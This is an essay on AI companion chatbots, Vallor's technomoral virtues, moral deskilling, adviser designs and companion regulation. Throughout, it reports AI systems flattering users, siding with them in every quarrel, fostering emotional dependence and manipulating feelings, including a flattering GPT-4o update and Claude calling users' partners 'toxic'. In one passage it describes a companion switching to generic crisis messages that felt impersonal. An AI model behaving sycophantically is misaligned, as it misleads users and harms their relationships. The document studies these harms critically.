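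### What the virtues ask of someone who broke a promise

The person who cancelled on a friend could use several of these virtues before, during and after the conversation with the companion.

Honesty would affect how they tell the story. "I couldn't make it" leaves out the promise, the short notice and their choice to stay at home. An honest user would include all three, although even honest people leave out what they haven't noticed. For Vallor, honesty also requires skill in expressing the truth. An honest apology wouldn't invent an illness, but it needn't begin with a long account of how bad the week was.

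Vallor defines humility partly as giving up the blind faith that new technology leads to mastery and control. A humble user would remember that they don't know why the companion answered as it did. They would treat its reassurance as weak evidence and give more weight to its rare objections.

Empathy in Vallor's sense requires the user to be moved by the friend's anger and disappointment and to do something as a result, so picturing the friend's morning isn't enough, even if the companion describes it vividly. Care, as Vallor defines it, requires meeting people's needs personally. The friend may still have a flat full of boxes, and the user could offer to spend Saturday unpacking them. The companion might write a better apology than the user would, but then the user wouldn't be meeting the friend's need personally, and a friend who later learned where the apology came from might feel let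 down again.

Perspective would help the user see the cancellation as part of a pattern. If this was the third time in a year, the friend may be angry about more than the move. The pattern could also be reassuring, since one lapse in ten years of reliable friendship doesn't make someone a bad friend. A user with perspective might also look back over their conversations with the companion and notice that it has taken their side in every quarrel since the spring.

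These virtues can conflict. Honesty might favour admitting "I just didn't feel like coming", while care might favour leaving that out until the friend has calmed down. Technomoral wisdom is the ability to settle such conflicts and to decide what part technology should play. Vallor's *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* describes wisdom as expertise combined with a habit of regulating oneself in the light of one's values as a whole. A wise user might ring the friend before talking to the companion, so that its reassurance couldn't put them off the call. They would also need some courage, because ringing an angry friend is harder than opening an app.

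### How technology can weaken moral skills

Vallor is also known for the idea of moral deskilling. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, expects people to lose skill at making moral decisions as they delegate more of them to AI, unless they make an effort to keep it. The idea comes from research on work. Sociologists used "deskilling" to describe how automated machine tools devalued the skills of machinists. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, applies it to automated weapons, new media and social robots. Together with her earlier paper on military virtue, this gives an argument in four steps:

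1. People acquire moral skills through repeated practice, with opportunities to learn from mistakes and from more skilled people.
2. Practical wisdom and virtue require these skills. A person also needs to use them reliably and for good reasons, so having the skills isn't enough.
3. Technology can take over the practice or remove the occasions for it.
4. People may then lose the skills, or never acquire them, and so fall short of practical wisdom.

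Vallor's military example shows why human oversight may not solve the problem. Suppose a weapon selects its own targets and a soldier can veto its choices. To know when to use the veto, the soldier needs to be good at judging targets, and people become good at that by doing it. If machines have made these judgments for a generation, nobody may be left who is qualified to overrule them. Similarly, a person who has let a companion judge their quarrels since age 14 may not be able to tell when it is wrong, so advising them to "use their own judgment" would not help much.

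The loss would matter to Vallor even if the machines made better decisions than people. She thinks it would be sad if machines made every beautiful and useful object and no human could make one, and much worse if people lost the ability to judge right and wrong. Someone who cares only about results will be less troubled, but may still want people to keep their moral skills in case the machines fail.

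The third step is the least certain for AI companions. An autonomous weapon takes a decision away from a soldier, but a companion doesn't stop anyone from ringing a friend. It could even give people more occasions for moral thought. Suppose someone has 40 disagreements a year, talks 20 of them through with other people and never thinks about the rest. After getting a companion, they take 10 of those 20 to it instead, along with 15 that they would have ignored. They now think about 35 disagreements a year, which gives them more practice at putting a quarrel into words, but they talk only 10 through with other people, so they get half as much practice at hearing somebody object.

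The evidence so far doesn't show which of these changes matters more. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found no loss of intellectual humility, but it lasted three weeks, which is a short time to lose a skill that took years to develop. Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. She also mentions a false alarm from the 1920s, when people worried that the telephone would isolate them and weaken their capacity for moral interaction.

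### Could companions improve moral skills?

Office computers freed many people from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and Vallor thinks technology can improve moral skills too. She suggests that AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or show them how well their habits fit the standards of their profession, instead of deciding for them. Similarly, an AI companion with a long memory might mention to a user that this is the third time they have cancelled on a friend, then leave them to decide what to do about it.

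Companions might also help people practise talking to one another. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius says in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that companions can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us, but that they help some users get better at talking with their human friends. Some of the young people Chen and Hiniker interviewed about their AI romances described a similar benefit.

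The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, which outlines a research project on moral deskilling, suggests that if AI took over some moral tasks, people would have more time for the most demanding parts of their personal relationships. That might work for a manager who spends hours making holiday rotas fair, but it works less well for AI companions, because deciding whether you owe a friend an apology is itself one of those demanding parts.

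Vallor argues in the 2015 paper that market and cultural forces aren't currently pushing technology towards these benefits. A companion that reminded users of their broken promises might be good for them and still lose customers to one that didn't.

### What Vallor says about companion chatbots

Vallor discusses companion and romance chatbots directly in *The AI Mirror* (2024). The University of Helsinki's *Writing exercise about AI companionship* quotes the book at length and invites companion users to say where they disagree. Vallor recognises that people use these chatbots for different reasons, such as wanting company when their friends are busy, looking for something safer after an abusive relationship, or practising for conversations that make them anxious. She doesn't condemn using a chatbot as light entertainment or temporary comfort, but says treating it as a replacement for human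 love, or an improvement on it, "is a calamity".

Vallor's main reason is that a chatbot requires nothing of its user. It will still be available the day after a user is rude to it, and it responds to kindness with even more kindness. She thinks the richest part of love is discovering that you care as much about another person's possibilities as about your own, but a product has no possibilities to care about. She also warns that chatbots can seriously harm people, and that "there is no safe way to manipulate user's emotions."

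When Vallor calls AI a mirror, she mostly means that it reflects the recorded words of the huge number of people whose writing went into its training data, while Mlonyeni means that a companion reflects its own user. The difference matters when someone wants a second opinion. Unlike a companion that reflected only its user, one that reflected only humanity's past could still tell the person who cancelled that most people would be upset. But Vallor comes close to Mlonyeni's view when she writes that many users prefer chatbots precisely because they can reflect only what the user wants to see.

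The book also describes a "space of moral reasons", in which people offer one another moral reasons and assess them. According to *AI & relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post about the book, Vallor worries that this space is shrinking as people rely on automated decisions that nobody can explain. That worry applies more to a bank's loan software than to a companion, which will discuss reasons at length. With a companion, the greater danger is that most of the reasons will support one side.

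In *AI Is the Black Mirror*, a December 2024 interview in Nautilus, Vallor said that society needs to "reassert a confidence in human thinking and judgment". This advice could apply even to people whom a chatbot has made too sure of themselves. A user could doubt their ability to think a quarrel through, and so keep asking the companion for verdicts, yet be too confident that they were right because the verdicts are always favourable.

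A review of the book in the magazine Comment praises Vallor's diagnosis but finds her advice "frustratingly vague". For example, she says AI can help people care for their homes and communities but gives few details of how. Her defenders could reply that virtue ethics is meant to produce people who can work out the details for themselves, but that is less helpful to someone who has to decide now whether to trust what their companion has told them.

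### Is there a virtue for emotional bubbles?

In *Personal AI, deception, and the problem of emotional bubbles*, Mlonyeni says that people have no technovirtues that can handle emotional bubbles, in which a companion's reflection of the user's own emotions seems like support from someone else. Mlonyeni therefore recommends great caution in developing and marketing companions that tailor themselves to one user.

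Several virtues could make the problem worse, which is one reason to take this claim seriously. Humble people doubt their own judgment and ask for a second opinion, and a companion seems to offer one. Honest people describe their feelings frankly, which gives the companion more to reflect back. Empathetic people respond to signs of emotion, so they may be especially moved when a companion says it is angry on their behalf. The person who cancelled could show all three virtues and end the evening more convinced that the friend was unreasonable.

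Howard Curzer's 2018 critique of Vallor's book supports part of this worry. Curzer argues that technology requires changes to the virtues themselves and proposes eight. He also lists four challenges to virtue ethics beyond the seven threats Vallor identifies. With AI companions, empathy might have to include asking whether there is anyone to empathise with. Vallor can accept such criticism fairly easily, because she expects people to revise her list. But his criticism does mean that someone with the traditional virtues may be less prepared than they think.

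Some philosophers think technomoral wisdom should include the ability to tell real social partners from simulations. A person with this skill can step back from the immediate impression that someone is there and stay aware of the wider situation while the conversation continues. This skill is at least a candidate for the virtue that Mlonyeni says is missing. But users also need to know where a companion's opinions come from, because recognising it as a simulation doesn't reveal whether it is repeating their own attitudes.

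### Correcting something that feels like confirmation

Helton (2026) argues in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* that some people know their companion doesn't care about them and still constantly experience it as caring. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after we have measured them and found that they are the same length.

The illusion also gives some reason for hope, because a carpenter who knows about it can still cut both boards to the right length by trusting the ruler over the impression. Likewise, a user might feel vindicated by a companion and still decide to apologise. But the user needs a way to check that feeling, and a companion is poorly suited to provide one, as Leuenberger notes, because it relies on the user's own account. The friend, or someone else who knows them both, could correct the user's view.

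Users also have to notice that they need to check, which is difficult with a companion that mirrors their views, because it doesn't prompt them to think again as a friend's disagreement would. Knowing about the problem in general may not be enough either, since the warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested had no significant effect on how right people felt they were.

A fixed habit might work better than relying on people to notice. Before opening the app, the user could write down what the friend would say, or the user could decide never to count a companion's agreement as a reason for anything. The second is the kind of rule that Vallor considers too rigid for new technology, but rigidity is an advantage here because the user can follow the rule even when nothing seems wrong. The user still needs some judgment, since a companion that agrees may also mention a fact worth checking.

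Mlonyeni's claim therefore seems too strong if it means that nobody could keep an emotional bubble from distorting their decisions. It is more convincing as a claim about emotions, because a habit can stop someone from acting on the feeling that another person shares their anger, but there is little reason to think it would make the feeling go away. On Mlonyeni's view, shared emotions are part of shared values, so a user who made sensible decisions could still be wrong about whether anyone shared their values.

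Helton thinks such relationships are bad in one respect even if they do no later damage. A person who tries to be friends with a chatbot is using their capacity for friendship on something that can't respond to it, much as someone who sincerely practises a pseudo-science is bound to fail to gain knowledge. This differs from deskilling, because the person might remain an excellent friend to everybody else. Helton allows that benefits such as relief from loneliness could outweigh the harm.

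### Can people acquire the virtues without other people?

Vallor's account seems circular when applied to AI companions. She says that beginners need guidance from someone who already has the virtue, and that expertise requires correction from people who have it. But an agreeable companion is a problem partly because it can replace such people. Those who most need the virtues to resist it may therefore have the least opportunity to acquire them.

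For most adults this isn't a serious obstacle. They learned to keep promises and take criticism from parents, friends and colleagues long before they had a companion, and they can use those skills when they talk to one. The objection is stronger for children and for very isolated adults. A review of *Technology and the Virtues* adds that trusted role models were already becoming harder to identify, because industrialisation and new forms of transport and communication had broken up many families and local communities.

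A well-designed companion might itself be the role model. Vallor rejected this idea for military robots in 2013 because they think and react too differently from humans. That reason is weaker for current companions, which talk much more like people. But a companion still can't show anyone how to keep a promise when tired, because it never gets tired. It can describe and praise the virtue, which may help a person who has already seen somebody practise it.

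### Do people have stable characters at all?

Vallor quotes Aristotle's view that virtuous acts must come from "a firm and unchangeable character". Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that many people have such a character. Their best-known evidence includes a 1973 experiment in which a small change in circumstances had a large effect on whether people offered help. John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students, who presumably valued kindness, to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had been told they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late.

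If character is so fragile, a user's humility might not survive a bad week and a sympathetic companion late at night. Virtue ethicists usually reply that they never claimed virtue was common. The experiment also doesn't show that people can't improve. A person who knows that circumstances affect them can plan ahead, for example by leaving their phone in another room until they have spoken to the friend. Vallor's self-control could include this kind of planning. Still, the experiment suggests that changing the situation may often be easier than changing the person, and companies control much of the situation when people talk to companions.

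### Can technomoral virtues be taught?

Universities already teach students about these virtues. In Wellesley College's *An Exploration of the Technomoral Virtues* (2024), students matched each virtue with a fictional character, such as Sherlock Holmes for honesty and Atticus Finch, the lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, for perspective. Their project shows that they could explain the virtues and recognise examples, but not that the course made anyone more honest. Vallor argues that people can't acquire moral skill just by studying ethics textbooks, and she doubts that simulations are rich and serious enough to produce real virtue.

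There is better evidence that people can improve at some of the skills involved. Kruger, for example, found that girls reasoned better about moral dilemmas soon after discussing them with a peer, though this is far from showing that they developed a lasting trait.

No one seems to have tested whether training in technomoral virtues helps people handle an agreeable companion better. Researchers could do this fairly easily by teaching some companion users to write down the other person's side each time they discuss a quarrel with the companion, and teaching the rest something unrelated. Two months later, they could see which group was more willing to admit fault and, with everyone's permission, ask the friends and relatives involved whether they had received an apology. A positive result would show only that people had learned a useful habit. To call it a virtue, researchers would also want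 to see it in situations the training hadn't covered.

### Why should users carry the burden?

Asking users to become wiser may seem unfair when companies profit from products that flatter them. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at the University of Cambridge, says the real risk lies partly in how companies design chatbots to make users believe the chatbots care. With one update, a company can change how a companion responds to millions of people, whereas each of those people, many of them young, lonely or unwell, would have to cultivate humility separately.

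Vallor doesn't think users should carry the burden alone. In the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains 'Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures' on Lab Podcast*, she calls for attention to ethics when companies design a product, and describes regulation, responsible deployment and research into a technology's real effects as equally critical. Her virtues also apply to the people who build companions. A just developer would care about who bears the risks of a flattering product, and an honest one wouldn't script a companion to say "I've been missing you all day."

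With better companions, users would need less virtue, but probably still some. A companion that never flattered anyone would still get only one side of a user's quarrel with a friend, and could be wrong about it. The user would have to decide whether the companion's criticism was fair, and then ring the friend.

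## Can companions be designed or regulated to support moral reflection?

Philosophers proposed artificial moral advisers, AI systems that help people make moral decisions, several years before ChatGPT. The proposals differ mainly in how much thinking they leave to the user. One kind of adviser works out what the user's values imply, and another questions those values. A companion could also send its user to talk to somebody else.

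### An adviser that applies the user's values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that takes moral criteria from its user, gathers the relevant facts and recommends whatever fits those criteria best. Someone who cares about animal welfare might ask it to find a restaurant. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". People who can't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers. Moral experts would add basic filters so that it wouldn't advise anyone to kill or steal.

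Suppose the person who cancelled on a friend had told such an adviser that they value keeping their word over comfort, unless their health is at risk. It might reply, "You were tired, but you weren't ill. By your own standard, you owe your friend an apology." The user can't easily dismiss this as somebody else's morality. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the adviser could detect physical states that affect judgment, such as low blood sugar. It might then recommend eating dinner before answering the friend's angry message.

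A person's values often don't settle what they should do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who puts family first and has been offered a promotion. The parent could refuse it to spend time with the children or accept it to support them. Similarly, "I care about my friends" could be a reason to apologise, or a reason to rest now and be better company next week. An adviser has to choose between these readings, and a sycophantic adviser would choose the one the person finds more comfortable.

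In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that this design leaves the user too passive. Once people have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the answer. This would give them little reason to question those values, and if the machine broke down, they might decide no better than before they used it.

Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that surprising advice can make people reflect. A committed utilitarian (someone who thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being) might be told to give away most of their income, and might then rethink either their spending or their utilitarianism. But advice that suits the user probably won't prompt reflection. Someone who had ranked their own comfort first, for example, would be told that cancelling was fine.

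### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant instead. The user gives a first answer to a moral problem, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant would check factual claims, ask what vague words mean and point out inconsistencies. It would also mention relevant ethical theories, warn the user about tiredness or hunger, and help them carry out what they decide. It is meant to improve the user's moral reasoning, which Lara and Deckers consider more important than getting any one decision right. Lara (2021) defends the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that it increases people's capacity to decide for themselves.

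This assistant might say to the person who cancelled, "You think being exhausted was a good enough reason. Would you have thought so if your friend had cancelled on you? You also say you gave them notice. How long did they have to find someone else?" The user has to supply the missing facts and may notice the double standard without the assistant judging them.

Questions can steer people too, though. "Hadn't you had an awful week?" pushes the user towards an excuse, and "How would your friend have felt?" pushes them towards an apology. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral persuasion, the chatbot worked partly by asking questions, and Teng and colleagues report that participants found it no less likable or convincing than the chatbot that made small talk. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values, but they don't explain how anyone would build them, and a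 companion must have some basis for choosing which questions to ask.

They also doubted in 2019 that a computer could notice morally relevant facts unless somebody had specified in advance what to look for. In practice, language models can now do this. Given the friend's message, a current model would probably pick out the line about carrying forty boxes alone. Whether a model understands why that matters remains disputed.

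### A companion that sends users back to people

A third companion might reply, "I've only heard your side, and your friend is the one who knows what the day was like. Could you ring them tonight? I can help you work out how to begin." This design encourages the user to talk to the friend, who can supply the missing facts and is owed an explanation.

A companion designed to support moral reflection can easily do it badly. If it says "talk to someone you trust" whenever a conversation becomes difficult, it is getting rid of the user. Some people have nobody to call, and others would be calling someone who frightens them. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who found comfort confiding in an AI character during a depressive episode, until it switched to generic crisis messages that felt impersonal and made things worse. Offering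 to help the user work out what to say first is probably better than just recommending a call.

The designs can also work together. A companion could ask questions first, so that the user has thought about the other side before talking to the friend. An experiment on political discussion offers some evidence that this helps.

### Preparing people to disagree

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans in groups of three discussed work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them about their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered much the same questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated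 video.

The groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The scoring criteria included how well people justified their opinions and how they treated counterarguments. Writing produced no detectable improvement over the video, and left people with slightly more extreme opinions. That fits Haidt's view that people who reason alone tend to defend what they already believe.

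The chatbot helped mainly in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. In groups without opposing views, the quality of discussion was similar whatever people had done beforehand. A companion that asks questions may therefore be more useful for preparing to talk to a friend than for replacing that conversation.

The same language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and a sample of human judgments, but the scores might still be higher for people who had picked up the model's way of arguing. The topics are also very different from a broken promise, because someone can consider the case for facial recognition without admitting that they have hurt anybody.

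In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), novice designers responded to an AI agent that criticised their proposals. Those who argued with it interactively revised significantly more of their ideas than those who reflected alone, none of whom revised any. But those who reflected alone added more new ideas than a group the researchers led through the criticism step by step, so criticism may lead people to rework their existing ideas and produce fewer new ones. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant for personal decisions that waits to join in until users have written down everything they can think of. That seems a sensible rule for companions, because it lets users form a view before the companion can influence it.

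Ryu and colleagues, who tested balanced replies, have come closest to testing what happens when an AI challenges people about their personal dilemmas. Nobody seems to have tested whether a Socratic companion makes people more likely to apologise when they should.

### How people already use AI for moral questions

Huang and colleagues studied 5,370 Reddit posts and their comments from eleven forums about companions, mental health, religion and technology. Under the theme of AI as a "moral reasoning partner", they report that several people found AI conversations helped them step back from an immediate emotional reaction and think more carefully about an ethical question.

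This is thin evidence that AI improves moral reasoning. Huang and colleagues don't count how many posts described such conversations. In their longest example, which is about something else, a grieving person spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT and stopped going to Buddhist centres at weekends. The friend who wrote the post thought the conversations were therapeutic but worried about the long term. Judging by this example, a companion could comfort someone while drawing them away from a community where they might have reflected with others.

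Users' doubts were more detailed. A Muslim user warned that language models get fine distinctions in Islamic law wrong and sometimes invent references, while sounding convincing. A Christian was troubled by turning to ChatGPT more than to God. Others complained that it tells people what they want to hear. One user, however, said they had used ChatGPT to test religions for logical contradictions and had become convinced that Islam was contradictory. Other users disputed the reasoning. People who write on such forums may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually wary, so the study is better evidence of what users worry about than of how often those worries are justified.

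### The Anchoring Problem

Any companion that tries to help people live by their own values has to decide which values those are. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines a personalised adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and gives advice meant to bring the user closer to being that person. The difficulty comes when the user rejects the advice and says they don't want to be that person.

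Suppose the user told their companion in January that they wanted to become someone people can rely on. In June they cancel on the friend, and when the companion reminds them of what they said, they reply, "I've realised I spend my whole life pleasing people. I don't want to do that any more." Lang considers three explanations. The companion may have misunderstood what the user wanted in January. The user's values may really have changed. Or the user may still want to be reliable, but disown the value because they have just failed to live up to it.

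A companion can "drop anchor" by holding users to their earlier values, but this may stop them from outgrowing a bad one. Sycophantic companions already do the opposite and "chase the horizon", accepting whatever users say now, including every excuse.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser both have to give reasons. If the user claims that their values have changed, the adviser asks why, and it expects a better explanation when the change is large, sudden and convenient. For example, if a user announces a new philosophy of life on the evening they cancel plans, the companion might ask, "Did you feel this way last week, when your friend was helping you?" It doesn't overrule the user, but it needs an explanation before it revises its picture of them.

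Feelings can help tell the cases apart. Someone who feels they have betrayed themselves probably still holds the old value, while someone who now finds the old value foreign may no longer hold it. Lang accepts that these feelings can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but his guilt comes from values he would be better without. The person who cancelled might likewise feel guilty because they have always let friends exploit them.

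Co-reasoning seems the right general approach, but it relies on users knowing themselves and being honest about themselves, which are the abilities most in doubt after a quarrel. It also requires more justification for changing values than for keeping them. That protects users from convenient excuses, but it may be unfair to someone who is slowly realizing they were wrong and struggling to put it into words.

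Lang's adviser does not tell users what is right or whether their values are good. It tells them only what they would tell themselves if they were more like the person they hope to be. Lang replies that bad values tend not to survive close examination, which is plausible for values held carelessly but doubtful for those a person has defended for years. Another worry is that such an adviser would leave users alone with their own opinions. Lang answers that it would often encourage them to engage with the world. For example, it would be unlikely to tell someone who wants to be a more loving parent to spend less time with their children. But this protection depends on what the user aspires to, since someone who aspired to need nobody would get advice that supported that goal.

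### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares whether they have other support. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reason for themselves, partly because a system that talks to so many people could make their opinions more alike.

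OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, includes a rule against sycophancy. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

These aims resemble the Socratic design and the design that sends people back to their friends. They are still only aims, and OpenAI's rule against sycophancy did not prevent the flattering GPT-4o update. The conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" took place in December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so we can't tell from them whether the constitution has made a difference. Researchers could test this by running ELEPHANT's two-sided test on models from before and after its publication, using long conversations with stored memories as well as single questions.

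### What the law requires

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) attributes the recent burst of regulation to a series of widely reported tragedies involving companion chatbots. Australia, California and New York have enforceable rules. Lawmakers have concentrated on preventing suicide, protecting children and making sure people know they are talking to a machine.

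California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images, and remind the user at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. None of these requirements covers the moral advice a companion gives, so it could comply with all of them and still tell a 15-year-old that the friend they let down deserved it.

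New York's law likewise deals with self-harm and disclosure. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* describes efforts in Australia, the EU, the UK and several US states that also aim to protect children.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that came closer to addressing moral influence than anything in SB 243. Under the draft, companies could not design products with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or creating dependence. They also could not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, and had to remind them to take a break after two hours. But the draft also called for training data that reflected "core socialist values", so the regulator was not trying to leave moral questions to the user.

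The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Flattery that discourages a user from apologising to a friend is unlikely to qualify. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a European consumer organisation and a Sciences Po law clinic, finds gaps in EU law after tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It lists "affective mirroring" among the features that put users at risk, and is unusual in treating mirroring as a consumer protection issue. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) lists dependency, manipulation, privacy, child safety and bad mental health advice among regulators' concerns, but not a companion's effect on users' judgment of right and wrong.

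Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are artificial probably does little for moral reflection. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* cites evidence that knowing this can make people trust a chatbot more and tell it more, especially if they are socially anxious. The article discusses law professor Gaia Bernstein's proposal that companies owe users a duty of loyalty, similar to the one a lawyer owes a client. Such a duty might help, but a company could argue that loyalty requires taking the user's side in every quarrel.

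Lawmakers could require companies to test how often their companions side with the person describing a dispute, and to publish the results. This would at least help users judge how much to trust a companion's agreement. The law would not need to specify whose side a companion should take, since dictating its moral advice would give governments power over people's moral judgments.

### Would users leave?

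People tend to prefer an AI that agrees with them, so a company that sold a challenging companion might lose customers to a competitor that sold a flattering one. But people can enjoy a companion without finding it useful. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared three kinds of AI, the people who chose the approving one were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

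Park and colleagues found that people seem to like disagreement that is based on their own values. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers responding to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the decision that the person's values seemed to favour, and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared less about. The third started from the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. When asked whom they would consult, participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, about 8 percentage points more than the first.

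This suggests that a companion could keep its users by disagreeing in terms they care about. "You've always said loyalty matters to you, and that's why I think you should ring" may be more welcome than a lecture on promises. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from a questionnaire, so some participants may have wanted the "opposite" decision. Participants were also considering other people's dilemmas, and someone who has just been accused of selfishness may be less curious about the case against them. The preference for the third adviser weakened when people imagined using the advisers for new tasks, and 38% wanted none of them to act on their behalf, while 12% wanted none for consultation.

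A challenging companion might do more good than a flattering one, even if it loses more users. Suppose 100 people try each. The flattering companion keeps 90 and leads 5% of them to reconsider a quarrel, which is 4.5 people. The challenging one keeps only 50 but leads 20% to reconsider, which is 10 people. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the 50 people who quit the challenging companion, some of whom will have switched to a flattering one. The company offering the challenging companion would also be worse off, with 50 customers rather than 90.

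### When does challenge become paternalism?

A companion that presses people to apologise may seem to treat adults like children. It has only the user's account, a company set its standards, and the user may have opened the app for comfort. Some users already blame themselves too much, and a companion that encouraged more self-criticism would harm them.

A companion can disagree with a user without being paternalistic. A friend who says "I think you were wrong" still leaves the decision to the other person. Disagreement becomes paternalistic when the companion tries to get its way by other means, such as withholding sympathy until the user gives in, or raising the subject every evening for the user's own good. Lang places co-reasoning between docility and paternalism because the adviser can ask for a justification but can't veto anything.

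That defence works less well if users defer to the companion without any pressure. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant who had thought an action categorically wrong came to see it as ambiguous after an AI said it was, and another agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did. A participant who had dealt with a human rather than an AI said that everyone is equally informed about morality. These are individual comments, but they show how users could treat a mild suggestion as a ruling. It would help if the companion asked for the user's own view first and gave reasons the user could check.

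Users can also ask a companion in advance to challenge them. One Reddit user in Huang and colleagues' study had neglected work to chat with an AI character, then turned it into an "accountability partner" that told them to get back to work. Someone who often cancels on friends could similarly instruct a companion to object the next time. The objection would then be based on the user's own earlier decision. When the time came, though, they might tell the companion to stop, and the Anchoring Problem would arise again.

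### Would firm companions make people's values more alike?

A companion with settled views of its own could make its users' views more alike, while one that only mirrors its users leaves their differences intact. Suppose two people rate how acceptable it is to break a promise when tired, one at 2 and the other at 6 on a seven-point scale, and both talk to a companion whose own rating is 4. If each moves 30% of the way towards the companion's rating, they end up at 2.6 and 5.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.8. The average is still 4, so a survey that reported only averages would not show the change. With hundreds of millions of users and a handful of popular models, the effect could be large.

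Li and colleagues' experiment bears on this, because their chatbot was supposed to have no view:

| Preparation | Changed their rating while preparing | Average change by the end (7-point scale) | Narrowing of opinion within groups during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from a chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Written reflection | 23.0% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Irrelevant video | 17.4% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

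People who talked to the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but by the end they had moved no further than anyone else, and in no different direction. This is some evidence that the chatbot didn't push them towards a particular position. Opinions within groups converged most after the chatbot conversations, but this happened while three people were talking to one another, and different groups could have settled on different conclusions. Joint deliberation often aims at agreement reached through argument, so such agreement isn't a loss in the way that drifting towards a model's default opinion would be.

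Some convergence in users' moral views would be welcome. If companions persuaded more people not to cancel on a friend they had promised to help move that morning, few would object. Convergence is more worrying on issues where thoughtful people and whole cultures differ, such as how much adults owe their parents. On these issues, a companion has good reason to ask more questions, offer fewer conclusions, and encourage users to talk to relatives, who will disagree with them and with one another in ways that no single model would.
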